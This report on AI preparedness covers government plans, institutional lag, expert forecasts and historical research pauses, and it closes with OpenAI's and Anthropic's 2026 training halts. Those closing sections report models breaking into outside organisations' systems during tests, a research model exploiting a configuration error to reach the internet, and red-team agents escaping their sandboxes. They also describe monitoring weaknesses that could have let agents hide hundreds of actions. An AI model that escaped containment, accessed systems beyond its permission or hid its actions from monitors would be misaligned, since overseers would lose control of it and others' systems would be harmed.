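The Chinese, British and American governments all offer some help to workers whose jobs disappear. China's State Council wants to expand AI training, including for people seeking new work, use AI to assess risks to employment, and steer innovation towards fields likely to create jobs. The American plan calls for retraining and for an AI Workforce Research Hub to study the labour market, according to Michele Hujber's summary. The hub is also meant to plan for a range of possible AI effects, which most adoption plans don't include. The US Department of Labor highlights two workforce sections of the plan, one on helping workers adapt to AI and one on training people to build AI infrastructure.

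Britain has set up a Future of Work Unit, advised by experts from business and trade unions. Its duties include advising ministers on when new policies should take effect, which comes close to a trigger, but DSIT has not published a level of job losses that would put a policy into effect. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industry. *Budget Bytes*, from the trade association techUK, puts the whole autumn package at more than £700 million, including over £415 million for security.

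Rich countries already have unemployment benefits, which cover workers whether they lose their jobs to a machine or to a recession. These may be enough if job losses are gradual, but less so if many people lose similar jobs at once, because retraining only works when there are other jobs to move into. Rosman doubts that people can keep retraining if AI acquires new skills faster than they do. He cites French research which found that, since late 2022, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 8% in the least exposed. The research cannot establish how much of the difference AI caused.

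The plans contain less on liability. If a hospital's AI tool misses a tumour, the patient needs to know whether to claim against the hospital, the supplier or the company that made the model. The State Council promises only to refine AI-related laws. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report to the House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's rules.

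Courts can still apply existing negligence law, and some governments have addressed liability outside their AI plans. The EU's revised product liability law, for instance, covers software but is separate from Apply AI. In the United States, a bipartisan draft federal AI framework has stalled, leaving businesses with different rules in different states.

Somebody recently launched a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays many of the country's benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not finished their work. He asked for an urgent investigation, a review of the lessons for other departments, and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. The Budget provides another £500 million for work that includes testing frontier models and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

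These are reasonable measures, but a roadmap would have settled beforehand who reviews what after an attack. The Commons committee also says Britain lacks mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous AI systems. These gaps matter to AI enthusiasts too because, as the committee argues, Britain will get the full benefit of AI only if it spreads through the economy, and it won't spread if people don't trust it.

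Outside its AI Action Plan, the American government has made some preparations for cyberattacks. After an executive order in June 2026, it launched a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE in July. GOLD EAGLE uses frontier models to find software flaws and sends information about urgent threats and fixes to government and private defenders. According to Mondaq, the clearinghouse's terms are still unsettled.

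The possibility of much stronger AI gets the least attention. The AI Futures Project estimates a 35% to 65% chance that systems able to automate virtually all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Rosman, who reports these figures, warns that the group's models may be wrong. But even if the figures are five times too high, the chance would still be 7% to 13%, and governments prepare for less likely disasters.

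The State Council asks for "forward-looking assessment" of risks, but the risks it names are all found in today's systems: opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms. Burnham has gone further in public, warning that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency next year. The compact would still have to be negotiated, and Britain would need its own plan if the talks failed. Rosman makes the more modest proposal that South Africa test its existing economic and social policies against scenarios much more disruptive than current adoption plans assume.

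### What readiness rankings show

Governments often cite international rankings as evidence that they are prepared. The two best known are the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights and the AI Preparedness Index from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Both combine many statistics into one score per country.

The IMF's index covers digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. These conditions help a country use AI well. Good broadband and an educated workforce would be useful in almost any future, but a country can have both without having decided who would act if a benefits office had to switch off its AI tomorrow.

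Oxford Insights does count a plan in its index, but gives it little weight. The 2024 edition averaged scores for government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The government score was itself the average of four components, one of which, "vision", recorded whether the country had a national AI strategy. A strategy therefore accounted for one-twelfth of the total, so a country with no strategy and 90 out of 100 on everything else would still have scored 82.5.

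A country with a strategy could get full marks for vision even if the strategy had no budget, deadline or rule for revising it. A high rank is therefore only weak evidence that a government has written a roadmap, though it is good evidence that the government has the means to carry one out. Low-ranked countries can also have sound plans for particular services.

### The claim that the documents support

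China has set numerical targets, Britain has published its progress, and Estonia has put a programme into classrooms. It is therefore too strong to say that no roadmap exists, or even that existing plans lack numbers, deadlines or money.

The five plans do support a narrower claim, which is that none of them commits a government in advance to a specific, funded action if AI capabilities, job losses or failures pass a stated level. All five are roadmaps, or parts of roadmaps, for spreading AI. Other countries may have made such commitments, and governments keep some emergency plans secret.

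The narrower claim still supports part of the original complaint. A country can meet all its adoption targets and still have to improvise when a model is far more capable, or far less secure, than its planners expected. Britain could fix part of this problem without a new law or much money by publishing the level of job losses at which its Future of Work Unit would recommend action, and deciding now what that action would be.

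## Institutional lag: why planning falls behind

Publishing that threshold would take Britain very little effort, so it is puzzling that none of the five governments has published one. Scholars have written about slow institutions for a century, and three of their ideas come up constantly in discussions of AI: cultural lag, the dilemma of control and the pacing problem. Each implies a different cause for the delay and a different remedy, though people often treat them as one idea.

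### Three accounts of the delay

The American sociologist William Ogburn described cultural lag in 1922. He separated a society's material culture, such as its machines and buildings, from its "adaptive culture", meaning the laws, customs and organisations through which people adjust to it. Material culture usually changes first, and until the adaptive culture catches up, people live under arrangements suited to earlier conditions.

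Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. When most people farmed with hand tools, accidents were rare, and an injured worker could sue whoever was at fault. Railways and factories made injuries common, but workers still had to sue, and employers had legal defences that were very hard to overcome. He thought the United States had needed automatic compensation for injured workers since sometime between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states adopted it only around 1915, so he put the lag at about half a century.

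The dates of the laws show when this lag ended, but when it began depends on a judgement about when the law should have changed. A factory owner in 1870 might have denied that there was any lag. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the idea of lag survived criticism of its subjectivity because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something. Saying that AI law is five years behind also requires a judgement about when it should have changed.

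In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described a different trap, the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what its social effects will be. By the time they do know, they depend on the technology too much to change it easily. Collingridge put little faith in better predictions and wanted people to make decisions they could reverse, and to keep the means of controlling a technology after it had spread. A hospital following his advice might keep enough staff who can schedule operations without the AI tool. A company that publishes a model's weights immediately gives up the option of reversing that decision.

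The term "pacing problem" comes from legal scholarship. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". His chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) argues that legal institutions are, if anything, getting slower. Agencies must produce more and more analysis for a new rule to survive in court. Judges are slow too. In the American antitrust case against Microsoft, an appeals court complained that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, an eternity in the computer industry.

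Marchant also blames legislators for writing laws as if nothing will change. In 1990 Congress set graduated requirements for polluted states based on how far each exceeded the existing ozone limit, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the graduated requirements no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

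If a parliament could pass a well-drafted law in a day, legislators could update rules as often as the technology changed, which would solve most of Marchant's problem. Collingridge's dilemma would remain, because nobody knows what the law should require when a technology first appears. Ogburn's lag would shrink but not disappear, because families, schools and professions also have to adjust, and they can't do so by statute. The "evidence dilemma" that the United Nations panel describes is close to Collingridge's, so faster legislation would not solve it either.

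### Forty months of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026, days before that deadline, an amending law postponed most of them to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

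August 2024 to December 2027 is 40 months. If the length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubles every four months, it will double ten times in that period and grow about a thousandfold. If it doubles every seven months, it will grow roughly 50-fold. At the faster rate, four doublings would occur during the 16-month postponement alone.

This calculation illustrates the mismatch between the timelines of AI development and legislation, but it isn't a forecast. A thousandfold increase in the length of tasks models can do doesn't make a law a thousand times more outdated. For example, a duty to have a person oversee automated hiring decisions could make as much sense in 2027 as it did in 2024. Other parts of the Act took effect earlier, including its bans on certain uses in February 2025 and its duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025.

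Rules that contain a technical number become outdated faster. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that will cover more and more models as computing gets cheaper. The Act's drafters anticipated this and allowed the Commission to change the threshold without a new law, flexibility that Congress failed to provide for ozone.

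### What officials can see and understand

A ministry can prepare for an emergency without any new law, so slow lawmaking can explain only part of why plans are missing. Officials may also lack access to the most advanced models or the staff to assess them. Preparation costs money long before anyone gets credit for it. Authority is often divided, and experts disagree about how much time there is.

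Brianna Rosen, who runs Oxford University's programme on cyber technology policy and once worked at the White House National Security Council, complains in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* that governments see too little of frontier systems, including unreleased ones. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports her, because it surprised even full-time forecasters. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group now derives a figure of 1.7 from METR's assessment. A ministry relying on public information would have had little chance of forecasting this better.

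But greater access doesn't automatically lead to a plan. British officials probably know more than most because of the AI Security Institute, yet Britain's action plan has no triggers for a response either. Lack of access explains why governments are surprised, but it doesn't explain as well why they haven't decided what to do if that happens.

Rosen also points to a shortage of technical staff. The British technology department blamed limited resources when it told Parliament that it would miss five deadlines. Technical expertise takes years to build, so a government cannot fix the shortage just by hiring once an emergency has begun.

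Congress caused some of this shortage in 1995, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment to save money. The office's experts had advised Congress on science and technology, and Marchant quotes their 1986 warning that technological change was outpacing the legal structure around it.

### Early costs and divided authority

A legislature that closes an advisory office can show the saving in its next budget, while the harm from poorer advice appears years later and is hard to trace. A minister who pays for a backup system to keep paying benefits when an AI tool fails faces similar incentives. The money comes out of this year's budget, and if the backup works, voters will hardly notice.

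Legislators therefore tend to act after a crisis, when action is popular. Marchant adds that once they have acted, they may not return to the subject for years or even decades. When he wrote in 2011, every American environmental statute was overdue for renewal by Congress. Similarly, Burnham requested a check of British cyber defences only after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

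Early action was especially hard to justify in the case of AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalls that a few years ago it was difficult to persuade most policymakers to do anything, because people who looked only at what AI could do then saw something like the latest consumer app. Amodei heads Anthropic and has an interest in presenting the company as far-sighted, but his account agrees with Marchant's.

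Political risk is probably the best explanation for the missing triggers. A trigger is easy to write, but opponents can use it against the government that publishes it. If ministers announce that they will act when unemployment among young office workers reaches 12%, they will be criticized if it reaches 12% and they do nothing. They can avoid this by announcing no threshold and deciding later whether 12% is serious.

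Divided authority also delays plans, although its effects are more mixed. Germany and Austria passed workers' compensation laws in the 1880s, about 30 years before most American states. In the United States, each state needed its own law, and courts struck down early ones in Maryland, Montana and New York. But states acted quickly once the obstacles were removed. Five had working laws at the start of 1912, and 42 had passed one by 1921.

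American AI policy has followed a similar course so far, with individual states acting without a federal framework. Dividing authority makes a single national plan harder, but it lets one state try a policy before the rest are ready to agree.

A country that imports its models has a different problem, because the most important decisions are made abroad. Rosman argues in Daily Maverick that South Africa needs fundamental AI research of its own, since a country that only imports models and supplies data has too little influence over the technology. Such research would help officials assess a foreign model, but it would not give them authority over the company that built it.

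### Forecasts twenty years apart

Officials who ask experts how long they have to prepare get very different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). The dates it published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) are roughly twenty years later than those in the AI Futures Project's November forecast.

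| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
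| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same as for the experts | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The last two rows assume that general AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. A median of 2050 therefore implies a chance of roughly 40% by that year. Even these cautious experts think general AI could well arrive within the careers of people now leaving school.

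Different definitions explain part of the gap. An AI that could replace Anthropic's researchers but was worse than a good tax lawyer would meet the definition in the first row but not those below it. However, the AI Futures Project thinks there is roughly an even chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and that standard is about as demanding as the institute's. So the two groups also disagree about AI itself, particularly how quickly automated research would lead to AI that can do everything else.

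The institute's panel answered before METR published its assessment, so its members might give earlier dates now. Recent forecasting errors also suggest that they should. In another report, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company heads were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

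The AI Futures Project has instead overestimated the pace of progress. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in early 2025, described full automation of coding and then superintelligence arriving during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the forecast pace. A preliminary update in July raised that figure to 75%.

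The group's dates have also moved a lot. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the group had pushed the likely arrival of general AI back to between 2029 and 2032. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) were only slightly earlier, before the jump to 2027.

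The forecasters deserve credit for publishing these changes, but a ministry can't rebuild its plans every quarter. The November jump also depends heavily on METR's redacted assessment of a single company. Forecasters have tended to underestimate benchmark results, which is a good reason to move the institute's dates earlier. It's unclear how much earlier, because benchmarks mostly cover work that a program can check, while the institute's definition includes every desk job.

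Even if forecasters agreed on dates, they could still disagree about the economic effects. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The four groups gave fairly similar odds for slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, but people within each group disagreed widely. Even with rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year.

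Governments can reasonably leave dates out of their plans for AI when experts disagree about timing, but they should still have plans. They prepare for pandemics and major floods without knowing what year the next one will come. Disagreement among experts also lets officials choose whichever forecast would require them to do the least.

### When existing law is enough

Some legal scholars doubt that every new technology leaves the law behind. Marchant lists four problems that Lyria Bennett Moses has identified. A new technology may need restrictions that don't exist yet. It may be unclear how existing law applies to it. Old rules may cover too much or too little, or they may become obsolete.

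General law is therefore enough where none of these problems arises. A criminal who clones a woman's voice to trick her father out of his savings has committed fraud, and prosecutors can charge him without an AI law. Sexual deepfakes are harder, because a law written for real photographs may not cover a picture of something that never happened.

Laws written for a single technology also have drawbacks. In the introduction to the book that contains Marchant's chapter, Askland summarises those listed by Bennett Moses. Such laws may leave gaps, cost more to run alongside general law, assume the technology won't change, and unfairly benefit narrow groups. Bennett Moses doesn't oppose all such laws, but thinks lawmakers should weigh each one separately.

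The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists thought at the time that such substances were rare, but later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts insisted that only Congress could change the law, which it did in 1996. Marchant rightly uses the clause as evidence of the pacing problem, because Congress took decades to repair a known mistake. Bennett Moses could also rightly use it as a warning against writing a rigid rule around the science of the day.

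Marchant thought in 2011 that regulating nanotechnology would be premature, since nobody knew where it was heading. Amodei makes a similar argument about AI in 2023 and 2024, when he thought detailed laws would probably impose pointless paperwork and miss the most serious risks. As the head of an AI company, he has an interest in delaying regulation, but the Delaney Clause shows that the danger of legislating too early is real.

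This reply is a strong argument against detailed early rules but a much weaker one against preparation. Courts mostly apply general law after someone has been harmed, and a judgment three years later is little help to a claimant whose benefits have just stopped. The government can also train staff or keep a backup system without committing to a theory of how AI will develop, and it can drop either measure if it proves unnecessary.

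### Governments that moved quickly

Public bodies can act fast. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine that December, three weeks after Pfizer applied.

Much of the work on the Covid-19 vaccine was done early. In 2004, Congress had given the FDA a general power to authorise medical products in emergencies, so no new law was needed during the pandemic. Scientists had spent years studying related viruses and the technique behind the vaccine. The FDA had told companies months in advance what evidence it would want, including that a vaccine was at least 50% effective. The government had ordered doses before the main trial had results.

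AI regulators could copy the standing legal power and the advance notice, but they would struggle to copy the vaccine trial. Researchers could compare infections among tens of thousands of volunteers who received either the vaccine or a placebo. No test of similar quality can show that a general-purpose model is safe in all its uses. The pandemic was also an obvious emergency, so politicians got credit for acting at almost the same time as they bore the costs.

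American states have moved quickly on AI without an emergency on that scale. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026. Amodei says Anthropic also helped pass the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq.

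California's failed bill had already drawn most of the objections, and experts appointed by the governor had reported on what a better law might contain. Several leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks, so complying with the new bill would take them fairly little extra work, and Anthropic supported it. Amodei favoured disclosure at the time because it would produce the evidence needed for more precise laws later. Collingridge would probably have approved, since a disclosure rule is easy to tighten or repeal.

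The states could move quickly partly because they required so little of developers. Publishing a safety framework doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Amodei says that disclosure is no longer enough, and wants the government to require testing and to be able to block a release. A law like that would burden developers much more, so it may not pass as easily.

The EU also quickly postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, when the technical standards that companies needed were running late, and the amendment became law about eight months later. It was fairly narrow, and negotiators had to agree before the August 2026 deadline.

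## Pauses: what has been halted, by whom and for how long

When the technical standards for the EU's AI Act ran late, lawmakers gained time by postponing their own rules. Delaying the technology also gains time, and OpenAI and Anthropic each did so several times in 2026. Headline writers called almost all of these steps pauses, but the steps ranged from an 11-day stop in training a company's best models to a later start date for a model that did not yet exist.

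Halts differ in what they stop, whom they bind, what triggers and ends them, and what people are meant to do with the time. With AI, it is easy to mistake what has stopped because a model goes through many stages. A company can stop training a model, keep its own staff from using it, withhold it from customers or give up one line of research, and it can do any one of these without the others. If it only withholds a model from customers, for example, its researchers can still use that model to build the next one.

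A pause is a temporary halt to a stated activity, with a date or condition for resuming. A moratorium is a pause that a government or profession declares for everyone in a field. A ban lasts until someone repeals it. A delay postpones the start of something. Pacing slows the rate of capability progress without stopping it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly as moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. Repeated short pauses can amount to pacing, as can a permanent safeguard that slows every training run.

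### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

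In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed a much easier method of joining DNA from different organisms, which meant that many more laboratories would soon be able to do it. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the academy turned to Paul Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They urged caution with some other experiments but did not ask anyone to stop them.

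The letter set no end date. Scientists were to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them, and Berg's group proposed an international meeting to work on both. About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with filtered air. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, pressed for using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do with the containment they had.

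The moratorium therefore ended after seven months for most experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar approach into detailed guidelines. It began to relax them at the end of 1978, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared.

Berg later recalled that everyone had observed the moratorium, although nobody policed it. The leaders of the field supported it and were holding up their own experiments. It covered few experiments, so scientists could easily do other work for a few months. Anyone who cheated would have had trouble publishing the results. Many scientists also feared that Congress would write stricter rules if they didn't write their own. Very little money was at stake, since Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, until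 1976.

The guidelines had more force than the letter because researchers who broke them could lose their NIH grants. They didn't bind private companies, though most companies followed them. Some people who lived near the laboratories were still dissatisfied. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT wanted to do some of the riskier experiments, voted to halt them for three months, and later extended the halt. A panel of residents studied the question, and the work went ahead in 1977 under rules slightly stricter than the guidelines.

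Asilomar's organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This allowed participants to agree in a few days, but it meant that the moratorium dealt only with laboratory safety and did not give the public time to decide what it wanted from genetic engineering.

### The gain-of-function funding pause

The American government stopped some virus research in 2014. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Scientists call this gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new ability. It may show which natural viruses to watch for, but an accident could start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt that ended up lasting a year.

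In the summer of 2014 American government laboratories had several accidents. One may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Neither case involved gain-of-function research, but both made it harder to argue that the best laboratories could be trusted with it. On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread between them through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments, from any source, to stop voluntarily.

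The NIH halted about 20 projects and later let roughly half of them resume. Some researchers had complained that the pause halted useful work, such as developing mice in which to test treatments for MERS. The scope of the pause was also open to dispute. In 2016 the NIH accepted an argument from EcoHealth Alliance, an American group working with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, that the pause did not cover its hybrid bat coronaviruses. The NIH required the group to stop if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the virus it came from.

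During the pause, the NIH commissioned a study of more than 1,000 pages on the research's risks and benefits, and a government advisory board made recommendations in May 2016. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure under which a panel reviews the most dangerous proposals before the department funds them, and the pause ended the same day, after 38 months. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in the following years. The procedure did not settle the argument, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

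Researchers complied mainly because they needed government money, and those with private or foreign funding could legally carry on. A funding pause would have even less effect on the leading AI companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

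### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, just over a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually did.

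No major company paused in response to the letter. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he didn't present this as compliance, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. In May, Google said it was training its Gemini model. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. No government imposed a moratorium, and the six months ended in September without a pause.

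Berg's group had named experiments that any biologist could recognise. The 2023 letter set its threshold at GPT-4, but OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size or the computing power used to train it, so a rival could not be certain which training runs to stop. Most signatories also did not control the work they wanted to halt. By 2023, a company that stopped alone stood to lose far more than a biologist who had postponed an experiment in 1974.

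*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a different design, based on tests of the models. A developer stops certain work whenever one of its models fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the result and stop related work too. They all then analyse the danger and put precautions in place, and each resumes only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The OpenAI and Anthropic halts of 2026 had some of these elements, but no rivals stopped as part of the same scheme.

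### OpenAI's halts

The July break-in at Hugging Face led to the first series of halts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between late July and September, in which their models got into other organisations' systems during security tests.

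On 18 August, OpenAI described its response to the incident. It had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked the remaining workloads one at a time. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller training runs continued, partly to gather evidence about how the larger one would behave (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)).

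OpenAI paused work partly because of the break-in and partly because it had concluded on 7 August that its coming model Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of hacking ability. Many training and testing workloads involving Astra therefore remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. Staff told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

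Some of the new safeguards slow research permanently. OpenAI now uses software to monitor the most capable models during training and during tests that involve tools, and estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The software can also start a very short pause. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unlike the larger halts, this one has a trigger and a deadline that the company set in advance.

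These measures did not prevent a second incident. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days and also covered its staff's use of frontier models.

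OpenAI spent part of the time attacking its own defences. Teams of AI agents tried to escape from their restricted environments, and some succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. They moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and that none of the easy escape routes would have let an agent hide from its monitors.

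Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

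OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra for longer. It halted the release in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Halting a release does not by itself prevent OpenAI's staff from using the model.

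OpenAI also briefly stopped internal use of a model designed for long tasks after problems appeared during a limited trial. It wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. Tests never fully match real use, so OpenAI might not have found the problems without letting some staff use the model.

### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic's first halts of this kind came in the summer, after it found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are sets of tasks and tools that a model practises with during reinforcement learning, so training could continue in the others.

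The most widely reported step came on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

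News reports differed on which stage was delayed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) correctly identifies pretraining as the stage affected, although "delayed" would be more accurate than "paused" because the training had not begun. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) says the company was slowing a release, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) says it was pausing one.

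Separately, Anthropic is holding back the release of some models it has already trained. Amodei says the company recently stopped the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited how its own staff could use one frontier model while it continued testing. Neither restriction has a published end date.

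The third new measure is a waiting period. For the first 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a frontier model, it will not use the model for capabilities research. Staff may still use it for alignment, security and safety work. Anthropic calls the measure a trial. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

The 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic less than it might seem. If METR is right, AI is responsible for most of the company's recent acceleration, but researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety work, and a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could make the model both safer and more capable.

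Anthropic's staff transfers could slow the company down more than the delay does. Amodei says Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others. He prefers to call all of this pacing because he rejects a full pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

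### The 2026 cases side by side

Each of these measures binds only the company that adopted it, and the company alone decides when it ends.

| Company | What stopped | What set it off | What ends it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on latest models intended for release | Hugging Face break-in and concern about Astra | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Two weeks, over by 18 August |
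| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Same as above | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its frontier models | A research model gained limited internet access | Tests and repairs of its containment | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | Since late September, no end date |
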